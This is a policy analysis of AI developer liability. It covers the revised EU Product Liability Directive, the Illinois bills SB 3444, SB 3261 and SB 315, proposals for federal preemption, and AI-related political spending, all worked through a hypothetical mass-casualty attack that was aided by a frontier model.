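The revised law, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), defines software as a product. The AI LEAD Act would do the same for AI systems in the United States. The European rule covers software that customers use over the internet and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026). But information does not count as a product, so a developer might argue that the instructions its model gave an attacker are information, like the text of a book. The families would reply that the defect was in the software, which should have refused to write them.

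Liability under the directive is strict. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how people could reasonably be expected to use the product and whether it can keep learning after release.

If the attack in the test case happened in an EU country that had adopted these rules, and the developer had released the model after they took effect, the families' main evidence of a defect would be the missing safeguard. Under the directive, a product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so it would not be enough to show that rivals sold safer models. The families would have to argue that the safeguard had become so common that people were entitled to expect it. The developer would answer that the model was safe in ordinary use, and the court would have to decide how much weight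 to give a deliberate attack.

Presumptions might help the families, although the developer could rebut them. A court must presume a defect if any of these is true:

- the developer fails to disclose relevant evidence after the families have presented a plausible claim;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

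Once the families establish a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if damage of that kind is typical of such a defect. The court must also presume a defect or causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but faces excessive difficulty in proving it, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity. This second presumption may not defeat the argument that the attacker would have used a rival's model, since the difficulty there is in guessing what a criminal would have done.

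If the families prove defect and causation, the attacker's crime does not reduce the damages the developer owes them, though it could in American states that divide damages by blame. Neither a contract nor national law may limit the developer's liability to the families.

### Undiscoverable flaws and free software

A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is objective, so the developer in the test case could not rely on its own staff's belief that the risk was small, especially since most competitors had already installed the safeguard. The defense matters more when a model has a dangerous ability that no existing test could have revealed, because victims could then prove a defect and still lose. Member states may keep existing laws that deny this defense, and may deny it for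 further categories of product if they can justify doing so in the public interest.

The directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A volunteer project would normally qualify, but a company that gives away its model's weights might not, because supplying something free of charge can still be commercial. If the attacker had downloaded the model and removed its safeguards, even a company without the exemption could make a strong argument that the defect arose only then, outside its control. If thieves had stolen an unreleased model, the developer could escape liability by proving that it had never placed the model on the market or put it into service.

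### Which victims the directive leaves out

Only individuals, not companies or public bodies, have claims under the directive, though their heirs and insurers can take those claims over. The 200 families could therefore sue, but much of the $3 billion might fall outside the directive.

| Loss in the test case | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Deaths and injuries, including medically recognized psychological harm | Yes |
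| Private homes and belongings | Yes |
| A van that its owner uses for both work and family | Yes |
| A factory's machines | No, because their use is exclusively professional |
| A city's water system | No, because the city is not a natural person |
| A shop's lost sales, with no damage to its property | No |
| Destroyed family photographs on a home computer | Yes |
| Destroyed business records | No |

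If companies and public bodies suffered $2.5 billion of the damage, they would have to sue under ordinary national law, which usually means proving negligence. The AI Liability Directive would have covered any victim and any type of damage that national law recognized. These claimants therefore lost more from its withdrawal than any others in the test case, though the limits on its presumption would have applied to them too.

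The directive does not require developers to carry insurance. If a liable company is insolvent, member states are allowed, but not required, to compensate injured people through a special scheme, preferably without public money.

Fines under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, would not fill these gaps. They are civil penalties, and the Commission wrote in 2022 that the Act's sanctions do not compensate injured people. Under the Act, individuals can complain to a regulator and sometimes demand an explanation, as Verfassungsblog notes, but they cannot claim damages. A breach of the Act may still help them in a separate suit, as evidence of carelessness. A court could also presume a defect from the breach if it regards the broken rule as a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm.

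### Late national laws

Member states had until December 9, 2026, to put the product directive into national law, and many were behind. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), published in November, listed only Hungary and Croatia as finished. Another 12 countries had started, and 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland had not published a draft as of December 4, although the responsible department had said it would meet the deadline. Until a country puts the directive into national law, victims there generally cannot use it to sue a private company, though judges should interpret existing law to match it where they can.

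The national versions also differ, even though the directive was meant to make the law uniform. Finland and Sweden dropped the word "excessive" from the rule on difficulties of proof, which makes the rule easier for victims to use.

By then, law firms were advising companies on how to adapt to the directive. Matheson told medical companies to preserve their safety records and check for gaps in their insurance, because existing policies might not cover the new risks. Britain may follow the EU. In October 2026 the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms in England and Wales, proposed treating software and AI systems as products too.

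The 1985 rules still apply to models that developers released before December 9, 2026. But Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* warns that a substantial modification or update after that date may bring an older product under the new rules. Frontier developers update their models often, so courts may have to decide how large an update must be for the new rules to apply.

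## OpenAI and Anthropic on opposite sides in Illinois, 2026

On February 4, 2026, Bill Cunningham, a Democrat from Chicago, introduced SB 3444 in the Illinois Senate. The bill would have shielded frontier developers from liability for catastrophes if they published documents about their own safety practices. OpenAI supported it and Anthropic lobbied against it. It never came to a vote. In May the legislature passed SB 315, which both companies supported. That bill requires yearly outside audits and leaves victims' claims intact.

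### What SB 3444 would have shielded

The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois SB 3444) would have exempted a developer from liability for "critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer would have had to publish a safety and security protocol, follow it up to the model's release, and publish a transparency report at release. A developer that published nothing would have remained liable for negligence.

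News accounts differed on how these terms fit together. PPC Land (2026) gave both conditions correctly, but also wrote that victims would have to prove intentional or reckless conduct, which was true only if the developer had published its documents. Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, listed developing a biological or similar weapon as a critical harm in itself, but under the bill it was only one way a large enough harm could occur.

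Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, caused or "materially enabled" by a frontier model. The harm also had to result either from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting with no meaningful human intervention and doing something that would be a crime if a person did it.

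The Illinois bill defined a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 computing operations or computing power that cost more than $100 million. California's SB 1047 had required both. Because the Illinois bill granted immunity, its looser test would have protected more companies by covering more models.

The documents would have been easy to produce. The protocol had to include a "high-level summary" of how the company tested for critical harms, chose safeguards and protected its unreleased weights. It had to disclose whether the company used outside testers, but the company did not have to use any. Nobody would have checked whether the safeguards were adequate, and the company could redact trade secrets. Because the company had to follow the protocol only until the release, a company that promised to monitor its customers and later stopped would apparently have kept its protection.

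A company would not have had to publish either document for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee a material difference in capabilities or risks from a model it had already evaluated in a similar way. A company with a similar protocol could also have qualified for immunity by accepting the European Union's safety requirements for general-purpose models or by letting a federal agency test its models. A developer that complied with another state's "substantially similar" framework would also have counted as complying with the Illinois act. California's SB 53 had required large developers to publish comparable documents since January. If an Illinois court had found the two laws similar enough, those developers would have gained immunity by doing what California already required.

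### The test case under SB 3444

The developer in the test case was careless but not reckless, so it would have met the first condition. The attack's 200 deaths and $3 billion of damage would have passed both thresholds. The result would then have depended on how the attack happened and what the developer had promised in its protocol.

| Version of the test case | Does the shield apply? | What the developer could owe |
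|---|---|---|
| The attacker builds a biological weapon with the model's help, and the developer has published its documents and followed its protocol | Yes | Nothing |
| The same attack, but the protocol promised the missing safeguard | No | Damages for negligence, up to $3 billion |
| The model carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human intervention, and the developer has published its documents and followed its protocol | Yes | Nothing |
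| The attacker directs the cyberattack himself and uses the model as an assistant | Probably not | Damages for negligence, up to $3 billion |
| A biological attack kills 90 people, seriously injures nobody else and does $900 million of damage | No | Damages for negligence, up to $900 million |

The fourth row is uncertain because the bill also counted conduct that would amount to aiding and abetting a crime. The developer could argue that its model had aided the attacker without any human at the company intervening. The families would answer that a man was instructing the model throughout.

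In the versions where the shield applies, the developer would not have paid a civil penalty under the bill either. The bill set no penalties, even for the false statements it prohibited in one kind of certificate filed with the attorney general.

The bill's oddest feature, shown in the last row, is that a developer could owe hundreds of millions of dollars for carelessly enabling an attack with 90 victims but nothing if the same carelessness led to 200 deaths. The shield would not have helped OpenAI with the much smaller cases it already faced. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes* reports that Florida prosecutors were investigating whether ChatGPT had helped a student accused of killing two people at Florida State University, a death toll far below the bill's threshold.

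An Illinois statute would also not have changed other states' tort law. If the victims lived in several states, some could probably have sued elsewhere, under law that gave the developer no such protection.

### OpenAI's reasons

A Senate subcommittee that Cunningham chaired heard testimony on the bill on April 9. Cutinello (2026), in *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*, called the bill "an initiative of OpenAI", which suggests that the company helped propose it rather than only endorsing it later.

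Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI's global affairs team testified for the bill. She wanted federal regulation and warned of "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements that could create friction without meaningfully improving safety". She said state laws could still be useful if they "reinforce a path toward harmonization with federal systems". Jamie Radice, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company supported "approaches like this because they focus on what matters most", by which she meant reducing the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses in Illinois use the technology.

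Niedermeyer's argument supports common rules on what companies must publish. SB 3444 was consistent with that, because it accepted compliance with other states' frameworks and would have lapsed once federal rules overlapped with it. But neither California nor New York had given developers a liability shield, so adding one in Illinois would have made state law less uniform. Her argument also gives no reason why a careless company should owe victims nothing.

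A better argument for immunity is that companies fear their own research may be shown to a jury. SB 3444 would have left some of that fear in place, because its exception for recklessness depends on what a company knows. A developer that tested thoroughly, found a serious danger and released the model anyway would have lost its protection. If it had promised little testing and never found the danger, it would probably have kept its immunity, because it would have been careless rather than reckless.

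By April 14 OpenAI was describing its position differently. It told Politico and, in similar words, CBS News that it would work with states on a consistent safety framework. It wanted "enforcement mechanisms that provide similar penalties as California and New York for noncompliance", and hoped the state laws would shape a national one. CBS still reported that OpenAI supported SB 3444, but OpenAI did not defend the shield in its statement, and the bill as Cunningham introduced it did not include the penalties OpenAI mentioned. OpenAI may have been describing amendments it was ready to accept.

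### The case against the shield

Anthropic announced its opposition in mid-April. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, said a transparency law should not be a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Gizmodo, citing Wired, reported that the company was also lobbying against the bill. Fernandez overstated the bill's reach, since the liability shield did not cover reckless developers or smaller harms, but he was close to right about its effect on the families of people killed in a biological attack.

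Anthropic told CBS that it wanted to work with Cunningham on changes that would combine transparency with "real accountability". This is consistent with its 2024 proposal to rely on liability as a deterrent, though in Illinois it defended existing liability and did not ask for more.

The main objection to the shield was that negligence law already gives developers a reason to be careful, and the bill would have removed that reason for the worst harms. Suppose the missing safeguard costs $2 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of the attack from two in a thousand to one in a thousand, preventing an average of $3 million of damage a year. A developer that expects to pay for the damage saves money by installing the safeguard. With the shield, the developer would still pay the $2 million, but the benefit would go to other people.

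Real developers face less of this pressure than the example implies, because they may win on causation or be unable to pay the whole sum. They have other reasons to avoid a massacre, including their reputation and the likely reaction of governments. But the bill would have removed this incentive without replacing it, because a developer could have published its documents and still omitted the safeguard.

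Gabriel Weil, the legal scholar who favors strict liability, told Munis that developers would get "near total protection" in exchange for "a very weak requirement". He had worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability, so he was a participant in the dispute, but his description of the exchange is fair to the bill's text.

Anat Lior told Munis that liability for highly dangerous activities does not usually depend on the defendant's state of mind, and that SB 3444 set the bar "very low". The first point compares the bill with strict liability, which courts may well refuse to apply to AI developers. But the bill set a higher bar than ordinary negligence, because the families would have to prove recklessness rather than carelessness.

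### The Illinois poll

Opponents also cited a poll by the Secure AI Project, a group that was urging Illinois to regulate AI. Scott Wisor, its policy director, told Wired that the group had asked Illinois residents "whether they think AI companies should be exempt from liability" and that 90 percent opposed the idea.

That phrase is Wisor's paraphrase, and the exact question does not appear to be public. If the poll used similar wording, people were responding to a blanket exemption, without being told that SB 3444's exemption covered only catastrophes, excluded reckless companies and required some disclosure. Many people would probably refuse a blanket exemption for any industry. The poll is decent evidence that immunity for AI companies was unpopular in Illinois, but it does not measure opinion of SB 3444. The group had also taken a side, since Wisor argued in the same interview that AI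 companies should not get reduced liability.

Cunningham, the bill's sponsor, also expected it to lose its central provision. In an email that Politico reported on April 14, five days after the hearing, he wrote that the finished bill was "highly unlikely" to give AI companies broad protection from liability. Illinois, he added, had long held corporations responsible for negligence and would not treat the AI industry differently.

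### SB 3261, the bill Anthropic supported

Anthropic testified for Senator Mary Edly-Allen's SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, in the Illinois General Assembly. The bill would have applied to frontier developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. It would also have applied to companies with at least $25 million in revenue that ran chatbots with a million or more monthly users, if minors were likely to use them.

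Its duties on catastrophic risk went further than those in California's SB 53. A large developer needed a safety plan that, if followed, would prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk. It also had to put appropriate safeguards in place before releasing a model, and could not release or use a model that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk. New York's legislators had just removed a similar ban from the RAISE Act.

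Each year the developer would have had to hire an outside auditor to check whether it had followed its plan, whether the plan was clear enough to check, and whether its public statements might be misleading. The attorney general could have inspected the unredacted report. The developer would also have had to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger.

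The bill did not create a damages claim for a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress, although Munis wrote that developers "would be held liable" under it if their models caused such harm. Parents would still have had to sue under ordinary tort law. The bill required chatbot companies to plan for these risks and to report a child's death or injury to the attorney general within 15 days. A chatbot provider that broke the law faced a civil penalty of up to $50,000 per violation, and a large frontier developer up to $1 million.

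If the attack in the test case was biological and the model had given expert-level help, the developer would probably have violated SB 3261 by releasing the model without a safeguard that most competitors used. The state could have collected $1 million for the violation. The families would have kept their negligence claim and could have cited the violation as evidence that the developer was careless. The choice between the two bills was therefore worth up to $3 billion to the families, even though SB 3261 gave them no new right to sue.

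Two other proposals at the April hearing would have expanded liability directly. According to Cutinello, Senator Sue Rezin, a Republican, wanted to make companies liable when a chatbot's incorrect or dangerous information led to physical or financial harm. Senator Rachel Ventura, a Democrat, wanted to define AI as a product. Bethany Abbate of the Software and Information Industry Association, a trade group, objected that liability for the ideas AI produces would violate the First Amendment. Her objection is more plausible for a chatbot's opinions than for working weapon instructions.

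### How SB 315 became law

SB 3444 and SB 3261 were both still in committee at the end of April. In May, Edly-Allen turned to SB 315, a 2025 bill that originally concerned predatory loans, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). It had passed a committee in 2025, so it was already close to a floor vote. On May 11, she filed an amendment that replaced the bill's whole text with frontier AI rules and gave it the title of SB 3312, another bill she had introduced in 2026.

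The Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 on May 21, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The next day it sent SB 3444 back to the Committee on Assignments. The Illinois General Assembly's bill history, *SB3444* (2026), records four deadline extensions and no votes. The House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to 0 on May 27. Cunningham signed on as a co-sponsor the same day, and Rezin and Ventura were also co-sponsors, although the bill did not include their liability proposals.

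OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, the Daily Herald reported. Fernandez welcomed its "enforceable accountability". According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on July 6, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law firm noted that the annual audits go beyond what California and New York require.

### What the audits cover

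The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires each frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue to hire an independent auditor every year, beginning in 2028. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the findings. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models.

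The developer must let the auditor see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, though it can require the auditor to read them on its premises and limit note-taking. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework and disclosure rules, describes any material failures, recommends improvements and assesses its internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The attorney general is entitled only to the redacted version, whereas SB 3261 would have opened the full report to inspection.

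The auditor does not have to decide whether the company's safeguards are adequate. In the test case, an audit should have revealed that the safeguard was missing if the developer had promised it in its framework, but the developer might have passed if it had never made that promise. An auditor could still raise the omission, because the framework must describe how the company incorporates industry best practices. But SB 315 left out SB 3261's requirement to install appropriate safeguards and its ban on releases that pose an unreasonable risk.

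An audit could still be important evidence in court. If an auditor had warned the developer about the missing safeguard a year before the attack, and the developer had ignored the warning, the families would have much stronger evidence of carelessness. They might even argue that the developer was reckless, which could allow punitive damages.

### What SB 315 left to tort law

SB 315 gives developers no protection from damages. Its duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law", but it creates no private right of action. Only the attorney general can seek the main penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In the test case, the families would have the same negligence claim as before, which passing an audit would not defeat, and the same difficulty proving causation.

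The penalties match those in New York's amended RAISE Act, so SB 315 gave OpenAI much of what it had described to Politico and CBS, but not the shield. SB 315 omits the liability for weak safety plans that Anthropic had proposed in 2024, but Anthropic supported the law, as it had California's SB 53.

OpenAI moved its support from SB 3444, which included immunity, to SB 315, which did not. It is not known to have withdrawn its endorsement of SB 3444 or said that it no longer wanted immunity. Its support for SB 315 is weak evidence of a change of mind, because Cunningham had already said that broad liability relief was unlikely to survive. OpenAI could also accept SB 315 and still seek protection from Congress later.

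The Illinois case shows that OpenAI would accept compulsory audits without immunity in return. In March 2025 the company had asked the White House for liability protection in exchange for voluntary cooperation with federal experts. Illinois obtained outside scrutiny without offering such protection, and two of the largest frontier developers supported it.

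## Federal preemption and campaign money, 2025 to 2026

An Illinois shield would have protected developers only under Illinois law. Congress could give them immunity in every state by displacing state damages claims without creating federal ones.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reviewed earlier laws on new technology and found that Congress does not usually displace state law without a federal replacement. But a replacement can consist of safety rules that only officials enforce, which would still leave victims unable to sue. The families in the test case therefore need to know which state laws a federal measure would displace and which its savings clause (the part that lists exceptions) would keep.

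| Measure | State law it would displace | Families' negligence claim | New federal claim against developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, 2025 | Most AI-specific laws, for 10 years | Probably survives | None |
| Senate compromise, June 2025 | Most AI-specific laws, for five years | Probably survives, after litigation | None |
| Executive order, December 2025 | None directly | Survives | None |
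| White House framework, March 2026 | Laws on AI development, and penalties for other people's crimes | Unclear | None |
| Blackburn draft, March 2026 | Laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk | Survives | Negligence, strict liability and warranty |
| Obernolte-Trahan draft, June 2026 | Laws specifically on model development, for three years | Probably survives | None reported |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Laws on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | Survives | None |

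### The moratorium that the Senate struck

The House version of a 2025 budget bill would have stopped states from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models" for ten years, as quoted by the Center for American Progress. A critique on the Senate Commerce Committee's website argued that this would block wrongful death suits, because the Supreme Court has treated judge-made law and product liability claims as forms of regulation. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the bill's text mentioned "civil liability" requirements.

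The critique was probably overstated. The moratorium exempted generally applicable laws that treated AI like other systems with comparable functions, and negligence law requires reasonable care from everyone. Still, the developer in the test case would have gained another defense, and the families might have spent years litigating it.

The moratorium would have had a clearer effect on state legislatures. A state could not have enforced a statute that specifically increased AI developers' liability, such as the bills Gabriel Weil had worked on in New York and Rhode Island. But the moratorium exempted laws that made AI easier to develop and deploy, which might well have covered a liability shield like the one in SB 3444. In that case, states could have reduced developers' liability by statute but not increased it.

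In late June 2025, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz negotiated a five-year version of the proposed moratorium on state AI regulation. The state laws that would survive it included "a body of common law", meaning judge-made law such as negligence, according to the list quoted in Reason Foundation's *Next steps after the Senate rejected an AI regulation moratorium*. R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, which supports the compromise, says the original text had already preserved common-law claims.

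However, the listed laws would survive only if they put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, thought judge-made law was too general to impose such a burden, but they expected the phrase to cause a lot of litigation. In the test case, the developer would argue that a $3 billion verdict is an undue burden. The families would reply that a careless chemical company would owe the same amount under the same rule.

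On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill, as Inside Privacy reported. The moratorium also threatened state laws on child safety and recording artists' voices, so the vote doesn't show how many senators were worried about tort claims.

### The executive order

President Trump pursued the same goal in an executive order on December 11, 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to deny some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws, and asked two of the president's advisers to draft legislation that would preempt conflicting state laws.

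A president cannot repeal state tort law by executive order, and Trump's order did not try to. The task force could sue to overturn California's SB 53, but a negligence claim doesn't depend on any AI law, so the families in the test case would have kept theirs. The order told the drafters to leave certain state laws alone, including those on child safety and on states' own use of AI. It did not mention tort law, so the drafters could decide how to treat it.

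### The White House on other people's crimes

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, published on March 20, 2026, recommends that Congress preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens and prohibit states from regulating AI development. Developers would still be subject to state "laws of general applicability", which presumably include negligence law. But the framework also recommends that states not be allowed to "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models".

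The attack in the test case is a third party's unlawful conduct. If "penalize" refers only to fines and other punishments, the families keep their claim for ordinary damages and lose only punitive damages, which they probably couldn't get anyway. If the word covers any liability, they lose the whole claim, and the framework proposes no federal claim to replace it.

The broader reading would protect developers more than SB 3444 would, because it would not require them to publish anything and would also cover reckless conduct. A developer that knew of a serious danger and ignored it could claim the same protection as one that had taken every precaution.

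Other parts of the framework don't settle which reading is right. Its protection for general laws refers to states' power to "enforce" them, which describes a lawsuit by an attorney general better than one by a family. It also warns Congress against "open-ended liability", but only in the section on children. The framework only makes recommendations, so legislators would have to choose between the two readings when drafting a bill.

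### Senator Blackburn's draft

Two days before the White House published its framework, Blackburn released a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages that combined preemption with much wider liability. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) explains that developers would face negligence, strict liability and warranty claims over harm from their systems. Victims could claim for physical injury, property damage, financial harm, damage to reputation and psychological anguish. If a design was "manifestly unreasonable", they would not have to prove that a safer one existed.

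In the test case, including financial harm might give a claim to businesses that only lost sales. The families could also argue strict liability, but they would still need to prove causation.

The draft also contains a separate duty of care for chatbot developers, which would help the families less because it concerns "harms to users", and the 200 victims were not users. This wording comes from the draft's official text, the US Senate's *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence*. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general would enforce this duty.

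According to the National Law Review, Blackburn's draft would preempt state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk but expressly preserve generally applicable law, including common law. California and New York would probably lose at least parts of their frontier safety laws, while victims' families would keep their negligence claim and gain federal ones. A developer might save money on compliance but be worse off after a catastrophe. Alston & Bird listed developers' liability as a notable difference between the draft and the White House framework.

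### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would have left state laws on the use of AI in place. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

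Negligence law does not specifically regulate AI development, so the families would probably have kept their claim. The draft would have been more likely to preempt a state law that made developers strictly liable for carelessly chosen training data or missing safeguards. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a leader of the campaign group Public First Action, objected that the draft turned existing state protections into a federal ceiling. Industry and labor groups also opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

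Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill on July 23, with four co-sponsors from both parties, as LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records. Its safety rules have three tiers:

- Any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents.
- A company that also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years must publish and follow a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit.
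- A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending must also hire a federally licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether its safeguards are good enough.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) puts the maximum penalty for breaking these rules at $1 million per violation per day. The US attorney general and participating state attorneys general could seek it, and the Commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If the developer in the test case had broken one rule for 100 days, it could owe the government $100 million, but the families would receive none of it.

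The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits, or incident reporting. Trahan's office named SB 53, the RAISE Act, and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. The bill preserves generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, so the families could still sue for negligence. The developer might argue that a verdict for failing to warn the public amounts to a state disclosure rule, but the savings clause is a good answer to that argument.

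A state law imposing strict liability on frontier developers might also survive. The savings clause would not cover it, because it would target AI developers, but it would not need that clause if it imposed no duties concerning disclosure, audits or incident reports. The bill would therefore preempt much less state liability law than the moratorium, which would have blocked such a statute for a decade.

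A Just Security article argues against relying on savings clauses of this kind. Companies tell legislators that general law already covers AI, but then argue in court that it doesn't apply. In suits over suicides and violence, developers have argued that chatbots are services and so fall outside products liability. A savings clause preserves only the claims that state courts recognize. If the courts accept the developers' arguments, victims will need new legislation, which broad preemption could prevent. The FRONTIER Act leaves states more room to respond than the moratorium would have.

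### What a verifier's approval would mean in court

The verification organizations would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. In a negligence case, the test is usually whether a particular precaution was worth its cost. Suppose a model brings $50 billion of benefits a year and carries an expected $6 million of catastrophic damage, and a $2 million safeguard would halve that damage. The model would pass the bill's test without the safeguard because its benefits far exceed the risk. A jury could still find the developer negligent for refusing to spend $2 million to prevent $3 million of expected damage.

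The bill doesn't make a verifier's approval a defense for the developer. In the test case, the developer would probably show the approval to the jury, and the families would reply that the verifier never decided whether the missing safeguard was worth installing.

The verifiers themselves would get broad immunity. Victims could sue a licensed verifier only if its willful misconduct caused a death or serious injury. They would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in an ordinary civil case, and could not demand internal documents until the verifier had a chance to seek dismissal. Owners of damaged property could not sue the verifier at all.

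This immunity is sensible because a small auditing firm could never pay $3 billion, and few firms would accept the work if one mistake could ruin them. The government would also have to revoke a verifier's license if models the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. But the immunity could reduce what the families collect. In states where each wrongdoer pays only for its own share of the blame, some courts let juries assign a share to someone who is immune. If the jury assigned 10 percent of the blame to the verifier, the families might never recover that share, which would be $300 million.

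Trahan's November rewrite would turn the bill's preemption into a floor, leaving stricter state laws in force.

### What the industry asked for

A year before the White House framework, Andreessen Horowitz had requested federal control of model development and punishment of harmful uses. The framework resembles that request, though the resemblance doesn't show that the firm influenced it. OpenAI had requested protection from liability at the same time as Andreessen Horowitz made its request, and the framework does not clearly include that protection.

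The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimates that preempting state AI laws would improve the federal government's finances by about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It also can't show that developers need protection from ordinary negligence claims, because those claims don't come from the AI laws CCIA proposes to preempt.

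CCIA had also signed the January 2025 statement against Europe's AI Liability Directive, even though the directive would have made some national rules more uniform. Opposing it is consistent with wanting uniform rules in general, but CCIA's record suggests that it also cares about what the rules require.

In May 2026, CCIA asked Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont to veto a broad AI bill, warning of a fragmented regulatory environment, but Lamont signed it.

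### Leading the Future and its donors

Opponents of state regulation had meanwhile started Leading the Future, a large super PAC, which is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but cannot coordinate its spending with candidates. In its mission statement, the group promises to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" and the people who support them (quoted in Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026). Its leaders told Axios they would judge candidates by their commitment to a national framework that creates jobs and protects users (*AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). The group did not say in either statement whether victims should be able to sue developers.

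According to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), the network supports Democrats through Think Big and Republicans through American Mission. A nonprofit arm, Build American AI, can run issue advertisements without disclosing its donors.

The biggest named donors were OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, who together gave $25 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $12.5 million each in 2025. Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026* attributes millions of dollars to OpenAI, but other accounts list the Brockmans as the donors. Brockman's personal donation is some evidence of his own politics but does not establish OpenAI's position.

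Figures for the fund's size differ because they count different things. The network said it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but the main committee's filing with the Federal Election Commission showed $50.3 million. The Arizona Capitol Times (2026) called it a $140 million network, which matches the amount the group said donors had committed. Some of that money never arrived because Brockman abandoned a planned second donation of $25 million after protests from OpenAI employees, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a syndicated post-election report.

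The committee had $31.5 million in hand after transferring $10 million each to Think Big and American Mission, according to its filing for the second quarter of 2026 (Axios, *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, 2026). By the election, the network had spent at least $54 million.

### Anthropic's gift to Public First Action

On February 12, 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports candidates who favor AI safety rules. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) presented the gift as a response to Leading the Future. Anthropic wrote that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while politicians made AI policy, and it argued for flexible regulation. Such regulation could include disclosure laws without changing liability, so the gift is poor evidence that Anthropic still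 wanted the stronger liability it had proposed in 2024.

Reports differ on how much Anthropic eventually gave. At the end of June, Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) cited a person familiar with the matter who said Anthropic had given nothing beyond the original $20 million. In the autumn, Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reported that half of the $80 million had come from Anthropic. Anthropic might have donated another $20 million in between, or one of the reports might be wrong.

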